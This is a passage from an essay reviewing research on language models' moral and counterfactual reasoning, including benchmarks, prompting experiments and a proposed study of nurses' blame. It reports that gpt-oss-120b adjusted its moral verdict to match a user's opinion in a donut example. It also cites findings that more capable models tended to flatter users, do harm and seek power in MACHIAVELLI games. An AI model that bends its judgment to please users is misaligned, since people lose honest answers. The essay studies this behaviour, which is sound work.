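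*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether irrelevant detail makes a difference. Six models and some members of the public listed the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them and reached a conclusion. Hundreds of other people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which came from models. On 12 standard scenarios, no model did significantly worse than people on any measure, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. On 12 new scenarios, with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail, three of the six did worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. Its score implies that judges would prefer its answer to a human one about 41% of the time.

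The gap is modest, and the human answers had an advantage because the researchers had picked the best of several for each scenario. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, so the judges' preferences may not measure moral skill very precisely. The two sets of scenarios also differed in more than their irrelevant details, and nobody compared the same case with and without those details. The experiment can therefore show that models overlook relevant facts, but not that the irrelevant details were responsible.

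A later study from some of the same researchers did make that comparison and reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (July 2026), Kilov, Guyot and colleagues asked eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. The models then saw the cases again with added irrelevant details, an unrelated chat history or one of Shaw and colleagues' emotional stories. A program scored how similar in meaning the two lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored about 0.61. The added text often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not the main content.

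This is good evidence that newer models can still follow a case when someone adds noise. It is weaker evidence that they retain the most important fact, because the score averages over all the listed features. Suppose a model lists ten features of the nurse's case, including that the patient was beyond help. After noise is added, it omits that feature and repeats the other nine exactly. If the omitted feature's closest match among those nine scores 0.6, the average is still (9 × 1 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96, even though the omission could reverse the verdict.

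The study also didn't ask models for verdicts, so a model could list the patient's hopeless condition every time and still blame the nurse for the death. Since none of the changes to the cases were relevant, the test can only detect lists that change when they should not. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model giving the same generic list for every case would get a perfect score.

### Imitation or competence

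Julia Haas and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that researchers should test models for moral competence as well as moral performance. Libert and colleagues describe performance as producing acceptable answers and competence as the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues worry that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

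Changing one fact in an unfamiliar case is a reasonable way to test for imitation. A model that has only learned how discussions of negligent nurses usually go will probably condemn the nurse even when the chart removes the reason to do so. A model that passed many such tests would meet the sensitivity requirement, though it might still be imitating in some deeper sense. That would matter to Hills, but less to a hospital that only needs the verdicts to be right.

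Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to assess the reasoning directly in *MoReBench*. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write a scoring rubric for each of 1,000 dilemmas. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total, each weighted by how much it helps or harms an answer. Another model then checked which criteria a model's written reasoning met. On average, the 14 models tested satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 52.7% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. In one dilemma about an AI chess tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on the tutor may think less for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament.

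These scores may understate how well the models reason. For closed models such as Gemini, the researchers generally had only a summary of the reasoning, which could leave out points in the full version. Some experts also wrote high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, and these averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model reasons worse than a philosopher.

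Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, gave models the task that the philosophers had done. They asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and checked how much of the philosophers' rubrics they covered:

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its rubrics | Score of its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
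| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Models can clearly list most of the considerations that philosophers raise, including some that they can omit from an ordinary answer. But the two small Llama models did nearly as well as the frontier models, and one of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models are much better at identifying considerations than their ordinary answers suggest, or a long list of standard considerations covers most of a rubric.

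Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. When they had models rewrite 44% of the criteria in more general terms, the average score of 13 models' ordinary answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the original criteria combined several demands, which made them unfairly hard to meet. Still, specific criteria can be more useful for testing sensitivity. "Considers whether the omission made a difference" is fairer to different lines of argument than "notices that this patient was beyond help", but a model could meet the general criterion without having read the chart carefully.

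Neither study changes a fact and checks whether the verdict changes, so neither can detect either error. They show that models can name relevant considerations, but Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good rubrics and still fail in messier situations where it has to work out for itself what matters. A better test could build on the philosophers' criteria. A researcher could pick one that a philosopher marked as critically important, change the fact it depends on, and see whether the model's recommendation changes.

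## Whether weak counterfactual reasoning predicts bad moral judgment

Suppose a hospital finds that its language model is often wrong about whether a missed dose would have saved a patient. The hospital might conclude that the model will also be wrong about who is to blame. The argument for that prediction is:

1. Some moral verdicts are true only if some counterfactual is true.
2. Language models often get such counterfactuals wrong.
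3. Models base their verdicts on the answers they reach about these counterfactuals.
4. So models will often get those verdicts wrong.

The argument depends on the content requirement for some verdicts, but not on the process requirement, because it is about how models reach their verdicts rather than how every judge must reach them.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is true but covers only part of morality. A model could be very bad at counterfactuals and still judge correctly that a nurse was careless or that a failed poisoning was wrong. A correct counterfactual can even lead to a wrong judgment. If a model correctly infers that the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's rock, and then applies the but-for test, it will wrongly clear her.

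How often models get counterfactuals wrong depends on the model and the question. With reasoning on, the newest models that Clarke and colleagues tested got more than 93% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals right, and the shortcuts they found elsewhere in CLadder don't explain that score. Models do worse on open-ended questions that don't list the causes. A hospital's question about a missed dose could resemble either kind, so the hospital can't tell from any single benchmark score how often its model will be wrong.

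The third premise has the least support. Fränken and colleagues varied whether a harm was inevitable and found that models respond to a counterfactual stated in a story. But older models blamed people for a failed lift mainly according to how much force they exerted, not whether more effort would have worked. In Yu and colleagues' small models, altering the internal signal for whether someone could have prevented a harm rarely changed the verdict reliably.

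Sometimes a model's moral verdict depends on something other than its counterfactual reasoning, such as the user's opinion. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method for training a model to write reasoning that lets an observer predict how the model would answer a changed question. In one example, a user has eaten a donut that her husband was saving and thinks it's no big deal. After the training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote that people would typically judge this unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion, and it did. This is a single, hand-picked case, but better reasoning about the donut would not have corrected the verdict.

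### How the prediction can fail

Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the result. Getting a counterfactual wrong is a failure of the first ability, but it needn't lead to a wrong verdict.

A model may reach the right verdict through a learned pattern even when its counterfactual reasoning is faulty. Suppose it wrongly concludes that the dose would have made no difference to one patient, but blames the nurse for the death anyway because reports about forgotten doses usually assign blame that way. On the nurse's first ward, the dose would have saved 60% of the patients who died without it, so a model that always blames the nurse will be right in 60% of those cases.

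A model can also get the counterfactual right and the verdict wrong because it gives the counterfactual too little weight. It might correctly answer that the patient would have died even with the dose, then blame the nurse for the death because forgetting a dose is so careless. Better counterfactual reasoning wouldn't fix this error, since the model's counterfactual is already correct.

Let $c$ be the share of cases in which a model gets the counterfactual right. Let $a$ be the share of right verdicts in those cases, and $b$ the share of right verdicts in the rest. Then

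$$\text{share of right verdicts}=c\,a+(1-c)\,b$$

If the model's yes-or-no verdict always follows its counterfactual, and the right verdict depends on nothing else, then $a=1$ and $b=0$, and each extra point of counterfactual accuracy adds a point of moral accuracy. If the model ignores its counterfactual and blames the nurse every time, $a$ and $b$ may both be 0.6, and extra counterfactual accuracy adds nothing. A benchmark for counterfactual reasoning estimates only $c$, so a hospital also needs to know $a$ and $b$ to predict the verdicts.

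### Making a model ask "what if"

One way to test the link is to make a model think about counterfactuals and see whether its moral judgments improve. In *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023) tried this with Flan-PaLM, a large Google model, on Moral Scenarios, one of 57 tasks in the general knowledge benchmark MMLU. Each question describes two unrelated acts, such as driving very fast on a racetrack and driving very fast in the suburbs, and asks whether each is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. There are four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%.

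Their prompt led the model through five steps:

1. Pose as many detailed moral counterfactual questions as possible about each act.
2. Answer them and discuss their moral implications.
3. Summarize whether the person did something wrong, and why.
4. Choose the best of several such summaries.
5. Use that summary to answer the original question.

The researchers compared this prompt with a plain question and with the instruction "Let's think step by step". They also tried giving the model five worked examples, and taking a majority vote of five answers. The table gives the share of questions it got right:

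| Prompt | No examples | No examples, with voting | Five examples | Five examples, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 57% | 54% | 68% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 53% | 50% | 75% | 79% |
| Pose counterfactual questions | 66% | 66% | 73% | 80% |

Without examples, the counterfactual prompt scored nine points higher than the plain question, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored four points lower. This suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered as well as its length. With examples, the counterfactual prompt and step-by-step reasoning scored about the same. The counterfactual prompt was 2.6 points behind without voting and 1.9 points ahead with it.

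The comparison with examples is hard to interpret because both sets of examples involved imagining consequences. For the act of pushing someone into a wall during a house's demolition, the step-by-step example includes the point that the person may get hurt. The counterfactual example adds that the person won't get hurt if nobody pushes them, which a reader could already infer. The results may therefore be nearly tied only because the two sets of examples gave the model much the same information.

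Another problem with the nine-point gain is that many of the questions the model generated weren't counterfactuals in the sense used here. The full text of one scenario is "I cut many of the children's hair last week." Flan-PaLM generated questions about why the person had cut the children's hair and whether the children were happy with the result. Its answers were that the person was a hairdresser at a salon and that the children were happy, neither of which is in the scenario. The prompt helped the model fill in an innocent background, which is a sensible way to read an odd sentence but doesn't involve working out what would have happened otherwise.

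Other questions were more relevant. In one scenario, someone hides their grandfather's teeth because he loves a good steak. The model's question was what would happen if the teeth weren't hidden, and its answer was that he would eat the steak. That answer helps explain what is wrong with hiding them, but the benchmark score doesn't show how much of the gain came from questions like this one.

The answer format may also account for some of the gain. The original options are pairs such as "Wrong, Not wrong", which Ma and colleagues reworded for the counterfactual prompt as "Scenario 1 is wrong, Scenario 2 is not wrong". The new wording alone could have raised the score, because some models of that period did much better on these scenarios when they judged them one at a time or chose between plainly worded answers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model on one task and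 that some scenarios lack the details needed for a clear verdict.

### Later tests of the same prompt

Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Skin-in-the-Game*, tried Ma and colleagues' prompt on seven models and three benchmarks. Four of the models were old even then. For the other three, this is how accuracy changed from the plain question to the counterfactual prompt:

| Model | Moral Scenarios | Moral Stories | ETHICS (everyday morality) |
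|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38% → 50% | 60% → 81% | 66% → 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42% → 54% | 86% → 89% | 81% → 96% |
| GPT-4 | 78% → 60% | 84% → 91% | 97% → 95% |

The two weaker models improved on all three benchmarks, so the original gain wasn't unique to Flan-PaLM. But GPT-4, the strongest of the seven, lost 18 points on the task that Ma and colleagues designed the prompt for.

Sel and colleagues also wrote their own prompt, which tells a model to imagine the consequences of an act for everyone involved, put itself in each person's place, and consider the best and worst outcomes. The model mostly predicts what the act might lead to, rather than considering what would have happened without it. This prompt matched or beat Ma's counterfactual prompt in all nine comparisons in the table. The researchers had more reason to refine their own prompt than Ma's, but the result still suggests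 that weaker models gain from thinking about an act in more detail, whether or not the details are counterfactual.

Accuracy also depends on how the questions are presented. When Sel and colleagues put all their rival prompt's questions into a single message, its accuracy on Moral Scenarios was only 20%, compared with 71% for the full version, which used a series of messages. The questions were the same, so a change in accuracy after a multi-step prompt can't be attributed to the questions' content alone.

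For newer models, the counterfactual prompt seems to do more harm than good. Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, compared ten kinds of prompt, one of them based on Ma and colleagues' method. They used short questions from ETHICS, Reddit dilemmas from a dataset called Scruples, and pairs of cases that differ by a small edit. In one pair, someone puts either shampoo or sugar in a woman's coffee. Half of the edits should change the verdict and half shouldn't. These are the changes in accuracy from the plain question to the counterfactual prompt:

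| Model | ETHICS | Scruples | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% → 90% | 50% → 27% | 95% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% → 82% | 55% → 33% | 91% → 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% → 72% | 35% → 15% | 93% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88% → 85% | 49% → 39% | 92% → 83% |

All twelve scores fell. The results for the edited cases are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that counterfactual reasoning improves moral judgment, because those cases test whether verdicts change with the facts.

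However, we know less about the prompt than these figures suggest. It used about 13,000 tokens per ETHICS question, so Thomas and colleagues tried it on only 50 to 100 of those questions per model, compared with 850 to 1,700 for the shorter prompts. They also used one fixed template and a program that extracted the verdicts from the models' answers, which is harder when the answers are long. Another multi-stage prompt, which had models review and correct their own answers, did about as badly overall, so the problem may be long chains of instructions rather than counterfactuals. A strong model may also already notice what matters in a short, clear case, so inventing possibilities could introduce mistakes.

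These experiments change only how much counterfactual reasoning a model writes down, without making the model better at it. A more direct test would train a model on counterfactual questions with no moral content, then check whether its moral verdicts improved more than those of a copy given equally demanding training in something else.

The second copy is essential because many kinds of training can change moral test scores. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training a model on helpful answers lowered its score by 25.5 percentage points on a set of 67 English questions about moral reasoning under uncertainty. That study was about whether a model keeps compassionate values through later training, and it neither taught nor tested counterfactual reasoning. If a model's score changed similarly after lessons in causal models, researchers would need to compare it with the second copy's score to tell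 whether the lessons caused the change.

### Why causal and moral scores may rise together

Researchers can also compare many models, as Nie and colleagues did with their causal and moral stories, and check whether models with higher causal scores also have higher moral scores. But a positive correlation would be weak evidence for the argument, because more capable models tend to do better on almost every test.

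In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Larger models with more training know more, follow instructions better and lose track of long questions less often. These advantages would help a model with both a counterfactual question about a missed dose and a moral dilemma, even if it never used counterfactual reasoning in moral judgment or moral judgment in counterfactual reasoning.

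Models' scores on at least one well-known moral test, ETHICS, closely follow their general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks, including COPA, which tests whether a model can pick the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event. The capability scores correlated at 0.82 with the ETHICS scores.

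If counterfactual and moral scores are related only through general ability, the correlation between them should be roughly the product of their separate correlations with general ability. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between WhatIfBench and a general index, and Ren and colleagues' figure for ETHICS was 0.82, so the product is $0.94\times0.82\approx0.77$. For CounterBench, whose correlation with the index was 0.37, the product is only about 0.30. The figures come from different models and years, so this is just an illustration, but a correlation as high as 0.77 between counterfactual and moral scores could arise without any direct link. To find such a link, researchers would have to test whether, among models of similar general ability, those better at counterfactuals are also better at moral judgment.

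Scores on other moral tests don't rise with general ability. Ren and colleagues also used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures how much harm a model does and power it seeks. More capable models tended to behave worse (−0.50). They were also more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer (−0.67), as gpt-oss-120b did with the donut. Recognizing that an act is wrong therefore seems to improve with ability more reliably than acting on that judgment or defending it to a user who disagrees. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train models to behave.

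*MoReBench* compared the quality of models' moral reasoning with their scores on four general benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and coding. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. In the Claude family, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one. These results are weak evidence that skill at reasoning doesn't carry over to moral questions. With only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true one from about −0.35 to 0.67. Longer reasoning also had more chances to meet the scoring criteria, which may have favored small models that spell out every step. None of the four benchmarks specifically tested counterfactual reasoning.

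### A study that could settle it

Comparing cases within one model avoids this problem because the model's general ability stays the same. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A researcher writes 200 cases like the nurse's, in which experts agree that blame for the death depends on whether the dose would have saved the patient. Each chart contains enough information to work this out. The dose would have worked in half of the cases, so a model that always blames the nurse for the death will be right only half the time. The model answers the counterfactual question in one conversation and gives its verdict in another, so that the question doesn't prompt it to think about the counterfactual. It does as follows:

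| Model's counterfactual | Cases | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 150 | 135 (90%) |
| Wrong | 50 | 30 (60%) |

In the earlier notation, $c=0.75$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.6$. The model does much better when it gets the counterfactual right, as the argument predicts. But the 50 cases may be harder overall. If their charts are long and confusing, the model could misread the patient's condition and, separately, misread whose job it was to give the dose.

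The researcher could try to compare only equally hard cases. They could start with Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios*, which records whether each of 77 models got each of 895 questions right, and see which questions most models miss. But models may miss a question because the counterfactual is difficult. If so, matching cases by difficulty would hide the effect the researcher is looking for.

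A better test is to add the correct counterfactual to each of the 50 cases and ask the model for its verdict again. The addition could be a pathologist's note that says the dose would have saved the patient but doesn't mention blame. If the number of right verdicts rises from 30 to 45, the model does as well on these cases as on the others (90%), which suggests that its wrong counterfactuals helped cause the bad verdicts. If the number stays at 30, something else is causing them, such as the difficulty of the cases. A rise to 38 would suggest that both matter.

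The researcher should also repeat the 50 cases without the note, to see how many verdicts change by chance. The note might improve the verdicts by drawing attention to the patient's prospects, not by correcting a mistake about them. To check this, the researcher could tell the model to consider whether the dose would have worked, without giving the answer. If this alone produced 45 right verdicts, the model had probably been overlooking the question. With only 50 cases, the study could detect a rise from 30 to 45 right verdicts but not one from 30 to 33.

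If the note makes no difference, the model may also be giving the counterfactual too little weight. The researcher could test this by rewriting the other 150 cases to reverse the counterfactual and adding a note that states the new one. A patient whom the dose would have saved is now beyond help, and a patient who was beyond help would now have been saved by the dose. A model that gives the counterfactual its proper weight should again get about 135 verdicts right. A model that followed some other pattern in the cases, and keeps all its old verdicts, would get only 15 right.
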